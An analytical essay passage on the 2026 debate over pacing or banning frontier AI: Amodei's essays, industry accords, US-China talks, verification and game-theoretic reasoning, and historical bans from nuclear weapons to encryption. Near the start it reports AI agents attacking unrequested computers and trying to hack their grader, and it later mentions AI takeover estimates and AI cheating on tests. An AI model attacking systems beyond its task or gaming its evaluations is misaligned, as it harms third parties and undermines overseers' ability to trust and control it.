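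Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

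He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the second and third depend on other companies and governments.

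*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. It proposes instead that Congress require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. The events of 2026 therefore tested a milder demand than a ban, and companies or governments that refused it would hardly accept a ban.

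Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of rival xAI both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Karpf also notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A general slowdown can protect a leader, so it is fair to suspect Amodei of self-interest. That suspicion is less help in explaining why Altman and Musk agreed, unless they hoped a slowdown would hold Anthropic back.

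A company's statement that it would slow down is also weak evidence that it would stop. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma and companies in an assurance game would both say they would slow down if everyone else did, because saying so commits them to nothing. A company that lets outsiders inspect its work risks embarrassment over what they may find. Anthropic's first step is therefore better evidence than any essay, but it restricts secrecy more than speed. METR's October estimate indicated that the company that had asked for a slowdown was speeding up.

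Anthropic says that by leading the field it can pull competitors towards safer practices, which it calls a "race to the top". Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate".

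### What companies may legally agree

American companies that wanted to slow AI development together could face a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to develop better products more slowly looks much like one. Making the promise for the sake of safety may not excuse it. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that such competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence, holding that the Act makes no exception for dangerous goods and services.

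Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Leicht and Singer note the argument that the president might use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. But antitrust law targets private agreements, and companies would not need one if Congress required them all to slow down. A company may also admit evaluators or delay its own model without consulting a competitor.

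Leicht argues that the government would have to turn any industry consensus into law, because if even one major developer refused to join, almost as much risk would remain. Competition among American companies is therefore a reason for legislation, since executives who would like to slow down but dare not do so alone could support a rule that binds all of them. The delay argument's claim that competition must make law fail is persuasive only for competitors whom the law cannot reach.

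The Trump administration preferred self-regulation. Leicht thought in mid-September that the president was not interested in pacing and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks welcomed their acceptance of responsibility. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

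All six companies accepted the accord within three weeks of Amodei's essay, which is faster than most legislation passes. But the accord relies on moral obligation, and Basu summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. Because the accord lets every signatory continue at full speed, it provides almost no evidence about whether they would obey an agreement that made them slow down.

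### China's answer

China's foreign ministry first responded to Amodei's appeal by calling it "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer. Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to American attempts to contain its economy, and thinks the position may well change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the game, that would raise the Chinese side's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which American worry cannot do.

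Gordon Goldstein, writing in June for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was less hopeful. He thought that China had shown some interest in safeguards, but largely to reduce America's advantage, and that it was determined to close the gap in computing power. He also pointed out that Anthropic's June report, which asked for many companies in several countries to stop together, never used the word "China".

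Both readings fit a country that is behind. A slowdown would help China catch up if the leader slowed more, but a freeze on all countries would keep China behind. China could therefore reject a particular American proposal without preferring an unlimited race, and it is hard to tell from the word "fearmongering" which terms it would accept.

The United States and China have at least kept talking. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the treatment of AI more pragmatic. But shortly before Xi's return visit in September, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

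CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit in Washington produced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, but no major breakthrough. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the governments also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, since Trump uses the term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence" and days later ordered federal agencies to do the same.

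Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

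The promise by the United States and China to keep humans in charge of military AI is the closest the two countries have come to a shared limit on autonomous AI, since it concerns whether a person is involved in what a system does. But it restricts only use, so both countries can still develop whatever they like. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the promise will work. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a missile looks the same whether or not an officer approved the launch.

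The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains on the new goodwill. Each government seems to want protection against accidents while still trying to win the race. That would make sense if neither yet believes catastrophe is likely enough to justify stopping, or if neither trusts the other to stop.

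### Agreements without the two leaders

Other governments have tried to make progress without waiting for the United States and China. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings of serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

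Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres cannot make any country take part, and each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and China, can veto an attempt by the Council to enforce a rule.

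Neither initiative would slow a race between the two leaders. They might still make a later agreement easier, because governments that had already agreed on how to report incidents or test models would have less to negotiate.

### A ban in one country

If the United States banned the development of autonomous AI and no other country did, Harrow, the company with the hospital purchasing agent, might try to move abroad. Its engineers could leave the next day and its money could arrive even sooner, but a frontier data centre would take much longer to replace. The United States could also refuse to export chips to any country that hosted Harrow, though smugglers would get some through.

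In most countries, the same law would do less to limit frontier training. If Belgium passed it, for example, such training would hardly change, since almost none of it happens there. A Belgian company that wanted to train a large model could rent computing time elsewhere, and Belgium has no control over the supply of chips.

How much relocation matters also depends on whether the law restricts development, deployment or use. A ban on using autonomous agents in hospitals would work in one country because the hospitals cannot move. Harrow could develop its agent in Singapore, but no Belgian hospital could lawfully let it order gloves. The race argument therefore applies mainly to one-country bans on development and is much weaker against bans on deployment and use. Countries with those bans would still face some competitive pressure, because an industry without agents may lose customers to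 foreign firms that have them.

The greater worry for the United States is losing its lead. Contrary to the usual argument, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, claims that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers train their models on the output of American models and use methods that Americans discovered. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to copy or steal.

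The group estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. By these estimates, China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of its present speed after the halt. Scher and colleagues gave a catch-up time about half as long in 2025.

How far Chinese developers depend on American work is uncertain. DeepSeek developed many efficient training methods itself, so copying cannot explain all of China's progress. The slowdown in China might also come late. In the simplest pause that the group describes, American companies would spend all their computing power on serving models to customers. Chinese developers could keep learning from those models until they matched them, and only then would they have to advance on their own. A halt might therefore do less to protect the American lead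 than to delay progress beyond the current American level.

The group's case is stronger because American companies cannot yet protect their models against spies working for a determined state. If they built superhuman AI quickly, China might steal it almost at once, and the United States would have gained very little by racing. The group thinks that slowing the work while rapidly improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when a lead matters most.

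It gives an example of the possible benefit. In that example, full-speed development past the point where AI automates all coding carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from people. Regulation cuts this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The forecasters say they are highly uncertain and offer the numbers only as an illustration. Still, the drop of 35 percentage points is far more than the ten that, in the game above, would justify restraint against a rival that keeps racing.

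This is an argument for a temporary slowdown. The group expects domestic pacing to gain at most about a year, because the United States would speed up again if China were about to take the lead. It thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Amodei reasons similarly. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he answers the objection that China would win by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Supporters of a permanent ban in one country would need a different argument, showing either that the forbidden AI would harm whoever built it, making a lead worthless, or that the rival would adopt a ban too.

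China might follow if the United States stopped first, provided it also wants to avoid disaster, and the AI Futures Project lists this among its reasons for stopping first. But the country that stops first risks its rival continuing. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, China would have to be more than 50% confident that the United States had really stopped before following. A public American law, with open courts and a free press, would be better evidence than a promise, but a secret military programme would still be hard to rule out.

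### How rivals might agree without trust

Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts the main premise of the race argument, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She argues that this confidence doesn't require trust, or agreement about censorship, privacy or military power. She would begin with the dangers of AI systems that copy themselves or evade oversight, because neither government gains by losing control of them.

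She proposes that governments negotiate when AI developers must slow down instead of how fast they may go. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research AI does alone, more sophisticated attempts by AI to cheat on tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, developers would have to slow or pause specified work. Governments would probably find this deal easier to sign because they would not have to give anything up immediately.

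Signing early also has a drawback, because the two governments would later have to agree that a warning sign had appeared, and one of them might have good reason to deny it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranges from well below a doubling to well above it. If the agreement required a pause once the pace had doubled, both sides could cite the same estimate and reach opposite conclusions. An increase in chips would be easier to establish, which is a reason to give it more weight, even though it is a weaker sign of danger.

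Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that a government does better by complying. The invented scores show how penalties could deter a government that doesn't fear catastrophe enough to comply without them. Suppose both governments put the chance of catastrophe at only 5%, so that a country gains half a point by cheating when its rival has stopped. If inspectors have a 60% chance of catching the cheat, and sanctions then take away one point, the country loses 0.6 points to sanctions on average. That is more than it gains by cheating, so it is better off complying.

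Sanctions of this kind exist in Wagman's field. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering. The task force publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier. The listing harms those countries even if governments don't trust one another. But a blacklist threatens a small economy more than it would threaten the United States or China, and each would have to believe that the other could withstand the consequences of punishing it.

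In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not sign a pacing agreement that keeps it in second place for good. They therefore think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to offer to give up the throttling in exchange for pacing on both sides. Restricting chips is the obvious way to carry out such a threat.

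A country that is behind has less to gain from mutual restraint, because it would stay behind. Suppose restraint scores 3 for the United States but only 2 for China. China would then prefer to race while the United States held back, unless it put the chance of catastrophe above 20%, twice the earlier threshold. If throttling took a point off China's gain from racing, the threshold would return to 10%. The United States could also bring it down to 10% by making the deal worth a point more to China, perhaps by selling it chips for permitted uses.

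The threat of export controls works only if the United States would lift them once China complied, since otherwise agreeing would bring China no relief from them. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which leaves the United States less to offer in return. His position is easier to defend if China would use the extra chips to cheat, and harder if the controls are why it refuses to agree. China already sees some calls for a slowdown as an attempt at containment, and it may respond to pressure by developing its own chips faster, which would weaken later threats.

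Gordon Goldstein's main doubt is whether there is enough time to build a way to verify a pause. Anthropic conceded in its own report that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and that the world does not have decades for AI. Goldstein adds that any pause would need monitoring throughout the chip supply chain, and that a global pause cannot be achieved without Beijing. These objections count more against a treaty that has to work completely from the day it starts than against beginning with what each government can do by itself. The AI Futures Project recommends that the United States first try out pacing rules on its own companies, starting with a requirement to use between 5% and 20% of their computing power for safety research that they publish. This would give auditors some experience before they have to negotiate with China about access.

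## What happened to technologies that were banned or abandoned

Governments have tried to stop technologies before, and both sides of the argument about AI cite the results. Two surveys of this history reach opposite conclusions, largely because they cover different kinds of cases.

### Two surveys and what they leave out

For his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years. He counted official orders against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture, but not those by individuals or small localities. He found about 40, against things as varied as crossbows, bathtubs, blood transfusions and the internet. The longest included a three-century ban on exploration ships in Ming China and a two-century ban on silk reeling in Italy. Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and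 found that later bans were shorter. He thinks this is because products now go out of date faster, so bans on them soon become irrelevant.

The chart includes only bans that have ended, which makes bans look shorter than they are. Suppose five bans began in 1970. One ended after 10 years and another after 20, and the other three are still in force in 2026. The average for the two bans that ended is 15 years, but the average for all five is more than 39 years and still rising.

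Leaving out bans that had not ended could also produce the trend Kelly noticed toward shorter bans. On a chart drawn in 2010, a ban that began in 1700 could have any length up to 310 years, but one that began in 1980 would appear only if it had lasted less than 30. Recent bans would look short even if bans had been getting longer. Most of the bans Kelly counted covered only one country or culture, and he relies on the technology thriving elsewhere when he concludes that bans only postpone it. He admits that it is much harder to tell whether bans work while they last.

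Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have turned down promising technologies surprisingly often. He calls this technological restraint, a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons meant to scatter radioactive dust. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

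Maas thinks people overlook such cases because history books cover weapons that were built and rarely give more than a footnote to those that weren't. Even when people remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had expected it to work. His own list may be too short for the same reason, since some governments presumably considered a technology and dropped it without leaving a public record.

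But the list is also too long, at least as evidence about law. It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which failed partly because of their cost, and French hovertrains, which failed because of conflicts of interest among officials. It even includes the flying shuttle, which weavers could have used thousands of years before its introduction in 1733, but which went unused because nobody had thought of it, not because anyone showed restraint. Maas acknowledges that governments dropped some projects because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion was decisive in only a few cases.

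For centuries, hardly anyone in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because inventors and investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. There was no law to enforce, but the fear of losing their money was apparently enough to deter investors. This suggests that a real ban could discourage commercial development even if the police rarely caught violators.

A fair estimate of how often restraint works would start from a list of technologies that people considered feasible and very useful, written before anyone knew what would happen to them. Neither Kelly nor Maas had such a list, so neither survey gives a success rate. The six cases below can't provide one either, because they are among the best known. They are more useful for showing why some restrictions lasted and others didn't.

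### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It allows five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to keep their nuclear weapons, while the other 186 members promise not to acquire any. According to *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, the nuclear powers wanted few countries to have the bomb because that made escalation easier to manage and kept their allies dependent on them. The other members gave up the bomb expecting their neighbours to do the same, so their position resembled an assurance game, in which each player is willing to cooperate if the others do.

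Cheating on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is fairly easy to detect. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large industrial plants to make, and seismographs around the world pick up a test explosion. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency also check that members do not divert material from their civilian reactors. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea, the only member to withdraw, tested its first bomb after leaving.

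In the 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026. SWP counts more than 20 countries that have considered getting them since 1970, of which only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them now. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

These figures don't show that the treaty was responsible, because countries chose whether to join. Sweden could probably have built a bomb by the late 1950s, but gave up on having one in 1968 for reasons that included the cost and doubts about whether a small arsenal would deter anyone. It then joined the treaty, which required only what it had already decided to do. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure, while it was secretly working towards a weapon. Both count as members without a bomb, but the treaty could have made a difference only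 in South Korea.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these effects in 2016. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they used what was known about each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year, then paired members with non-members that looked very similar. Among these matched cases, the chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

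The comparison is valid only if the researchers measured everything that made a country want the bomb, and governments with nuclear ambitions try to hide them. If the countries that secretly wanted a bomb were also the ones that stayed out of the treaty, the researchers would credit the treaty with a difference that already existed. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. However, only six of the 13 statistical studies they reviewed had linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link. CSIS considers their estimate the most credible available, but warns that data of this kind may never settle the question.

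American protection also limited the number of nuclear powers, because countries such as Germany and Japan had less need for their own weapons when they could rely on the United States to deter a nuclear attack. SWP worries that this protection is becoming less reliable and that some American allies now discuss acquiring nuclear weapons, though none is known to have decided to build them. The five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row. SWP still expects the treaty to survive, because nearly every government wants the number of nuclear powers to stay small.

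Iran may be the hardest test, because the United States and Israel attacked nuclear facilities there that were under international inspection, and inspectors had found no sign that anyone was diverting material. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that in November Iranian members of parliament discussed leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Force can destroy a nuclear plant, but attacking inspected sites gives other governments less reason to accept inspectors. The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues would run the same risk, since it allows members to bomb data centres as a last resort.

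The NPT was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading after several countries already had them. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous atomic work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a lesson researchers draw for AI, that a rival will not consider a plan fair if it locks in another country's lead. Yet the NPT locks in the lead of five countries, and 186 others accepted it. The difference is probably that the Soviet Union was about to build its own bomb and most of those 186 were not. In AI development, China's position is closer to the Soviet Union's.

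The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is good evidence that a treaty can help keep the number of builders of a technology small for half a century, even when the advantage of building it is immense. A ban on superintelligence would have to keep that number at zero, and the NPT provides no evidence that a treaty can do that.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing offensive biological weapons and would destroy its stocks. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, he was under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. In 1972 governments signed an international convention, which took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspectorate to check compliance.

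The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but broke it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a massive expansion of the programme beginning at the time of the signing. In 1974 the government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ between 30,000 and 40,000 people. Civilian work was a good disguise because a factory that grows microbes for vaccines needs much the same equipment and skills as one that grows them for weapons.

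Even a fatal accident did not expose the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that the authorities blamed contaminated meat, had more than a hundred stray dogs and other animals killed, and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Western governments suspected a violation but could not prove it. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth 13 years later.

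Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that it was about ten times the size they had suspected. A study from the US military's National Defense University notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. *Nuclear blindness* adds that the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about the programme in 1993, and that Western experts had been unable to visit some military sites.

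This history should lower confidence in whistleblowing, which Scher considers one of the best ways to find secret AI projects. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and lasted 15 years before one of its senior scientists told a foreign government about it. The Soviet Union was unusually closed, and nobody was offering its scientists a share of a large fine for reporting violations. But closed states are the most likely to need monitoring, and 15 years is far too long to wait to discover a project building superintelligence.

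The absence of inspections also harmed the country that complied. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists over more than a decade for their history of the programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their finding that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same. The United States had stopped but had no convincing way to prove it. Inspections might have removed one reason for Soviet cheating, though probably not every reason.

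The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force after 51 years. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) reports that Mikhail Gorbachev tried to end the Soviet programme, and that the United States and Britain never got clear evidence that he succeeded. No country now admits to having biological weapons, and the American programme never resumed. Countries with nuclear weapons gave up little by complying, because they already had a more reliable way of threatening mass destruction. The convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which wanted biological weapons, and may have worked mainly on governments that did not much want them.

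### Human cloning and gene editing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered microbes might spread cancer. Leading scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments and asked others to do the same. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which the work could continue. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation report (Vermeer, 2024), describes this moratorium as a success that laboratories everywhere observed. The moratorium was short, involved a small community of researchers who agreed about the risk, and ended once they had rules they trusted.

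Efforts to prevent human cloning began in earnest after Scottish scientists produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996. Many countries have outlawed attempts to clone a baby, but governments failed to agree on a binding worldwide ban because they disagreed about the ethics. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Nobody had a strong reason to hurry, since infertile couples can usually turn to other treatments and a cloned soldier would take about 18 years to reach adulthood. Human cloning would also cause an appalling number of failed pregnancies if it went as badly as early animal cloning did. This record of about 30 years therefore shows little about whether bans can stop technologies that people badly want.

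Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that later generations inherit, has been harder to prevent. A precise editing tool called CRISPR became available around 2013, and scientists soon asked colleagues not to use it to start pregnancies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose DNA he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

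The authorities did not detect He Jiankui's experiment with gene-edited embryos in time to stop it. Other researchers knew about it and did not intervene, which Vermeer counts as a failure of governance. The work needed only a fertility clinic and a small laboratory, neither of which is conspicuous. But thousands of similar violations did not follow, and most scientists condemned the experiment. He Jiankui's prison sentence also showed that a scientist who claimed credit for such work could lose his freedom as well as his reputation.

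Scientists then disagreed about what to do. Some called for a global moratorium on edited babies, but others thought it unnecessary and unhelpful. American and British scientific academies and the World Health Organization later set out conditions for any future use without plainly recommending a moratorium. In the United States, Congress has relied on a clause in its annual spending laws that stops the drug regulator from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos. The clause lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

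The commercial motive has since grown. In 2025 the American start-ups Manhattan Genomics and Preventive announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease, and Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. Research companies are easier to find than a lone scientist, but they can also lobby for permission. In most cases, parents who carry a harmful gene can already avoid passing it on without editing, by having a clinic test several embryos and implant an unaffected one. If editing comes to offer traits that choosing among embryos can't, the present restrictions will be harder to maintain than they have been so far.

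### Nuclear power in the United States

The United States never banned nuclear power stations, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new ones no longer made economic sense, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. People who feared accidents or radioactive waste supported strict rules, and nobody could have evaded those rules because a power station is impossible to hide.

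AI Impacts describes the result as a halt from 1978 to 2023, but acknowledges in a footnote that this is not quite fair. The period runs from the start of construction at one station to the end of construction at another, Vogtle in Georgia, where work on the new reactor began in 2013. The gap between construction starts was therefore about 35 years rather than 45, and many reactors begun before 1978 opened during it. Even so, nuclear power has supplied only about 20% of American electricity since the late 1980s, whereas in 1973 the government expected it to supply 55.8% by 2000.

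It is uncertain how much of the decline in reactor construction was caused by regulation. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than utilities had planned for, high interest rates made stations that took ten years to build very expensive, and coal was cheap. Some planned reactors would have been cancelled under any rules. Still, the case shows that a government can suppress a technology without banning it, by making each project slower and riskier to finance.

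Other countries were free to continue, and France built most of its reactors during the American halt. But AI Impacts argues that American rules slowed invention worldwide, noting that countries still build reactors based on designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor produces 2 megawatts of heat, less than the 7 megawatts that one in Tennessee produced in the 1960s. AI Impacts suggests that innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, money and institutions, and that a cluster broken up by regulation usually does not form again abroad.

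If that is right, an American ban on frontier AI could slow progress elsewhere by more than the American share of the work would suggest. The comparison is imperfect because China already has its own strong AI cluster, whereas few countries in the 1970s could match American reactor research. The restraint on nuclear power weakened once electricity became more valuable. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed five years earlier and that its owner planned to restart.

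### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was mainly a government activity until the 1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, feared it would no longer be able to read them. According to Vermeer, the agency first tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding research on the subject. Someone at the agency then warned the organisers of a conference that holding it would break arms export rules, and Congress responded with hearings.

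In 1979 the NSA tried discussing encryption research publicly with universities. Both sides agreed that some research could raise security concerns and that the government's power to review it should have limits. For about two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed permission to export any, and they generally got it only if the product was weak or the government could obtain a copy of the key.

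The restriction did much more harm in the 1990s, when banks, hospitals and online shops all needed secure connections and the permitted encryption was weak. For years American companies could generally export only 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can test them all in about 18 minutes, but it would need roughly 10²² years to try every 128-bit key.

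Violations of the American controls on encryption software were almost impossible to detect because anyone could copy the software over the internet. Courts also began to treat computer code as constitutionally protected speech. A 1996 report by the country's leading scientific academies concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and the government removed most of the controls within a few years.

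Vermeer thinks the controls very probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption while they lasted, although the determined users the NSA cared about most could still get it. The controls also caused American software companies to lose business to foreign competitors and slowed the adoption of encryption in the United States. Engineers built the weak export versions into technical standards, and some of the resulting flaws were still putting computers at risk in 2015, long after the law had changed.

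Barnett and colleagues are right to list encryption among the failed restrictions. It is the closest precedent for a ban on open-weight models or on agents that a programmer can build from them. It is a poorer guide to restricting frontier training, which requires a huge data centre, because encryption programs could be written without one.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is often cited as a country that gave up a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in great numbers. The Tokugawa family, which ruled from 1603, ended the long civil wars. According to the familiar account, which Noel Perrin popularised in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the country then went back to swords until American warships arrived in 1853.

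The two surveys disagree on how long Japan banned guns. Kelly says a century, while Maas says 250 years. A gap this large suggests that the ban itself may be hard to identify.

Many historians doubt that Tokugawa Japan gave up guns. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), writes that farmers owned large numbers of them and used them to keep wild boar and deer off their crops. The government licensed gunmakers, concentrated much of their work in a few places and required owners to register their weapons. Local lords' domains kept guns in their armouries. Production did fall and designs changed little, but peace could also explain this, since the country fought almost no wars for more than two centuries.

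Japan's case is better evidence about rivalry than about prohibition. While the country had no serious enemy at home or abroad, neither the government nor the lords gained much from better guns. Once foreign warships threatened it, they bought and made modern weapons as fast as they could. A restriction on military AI might hold in a similarly peaceful world and collapse just as quickly at the first serious threat.

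### Whether only unimportant technologies can be stopped

Barnett and colleagues predict that people can restrain a technology only if it does not offer a quick, overwhelming advantage. The table compares the cases on this point and on two others that might matter as much. Cloning and gene editing have separate rows because their records differ.

| Technology | Advantage | Substitute | Ease of detecting violations | Result |
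|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection, for some countries | Fairly easy | Nine countries have them |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries | Very hard | Most countries complied, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other fertility treatment | Hard | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Small, but may grow | Testing and choosing embryos | Hard | One known violator, and companies now interested |
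| US nuclear power | Moderate | Coal and gas | Very easy | Construction starts stopped for about 35 years |
| Strong encryption | Large and quick | Only weak encryption | Almost impossible | Most controls ended after about 20 years |
| Guns in Japan | Large in war, small in peace | Older weapons | Moderate | Production fell, but people kept guns |

The prediction fits most of the cases in the table. Restrictions collapsed on encryption, which was valuable to almost everyone with a computer, and have held best on cloning, which is valuable to hardly anyone. But encryption also had no good substitute and was nearly impossible to detect, so its case does not show which of these three factors mattered. There are too few cases to separate them statistically.

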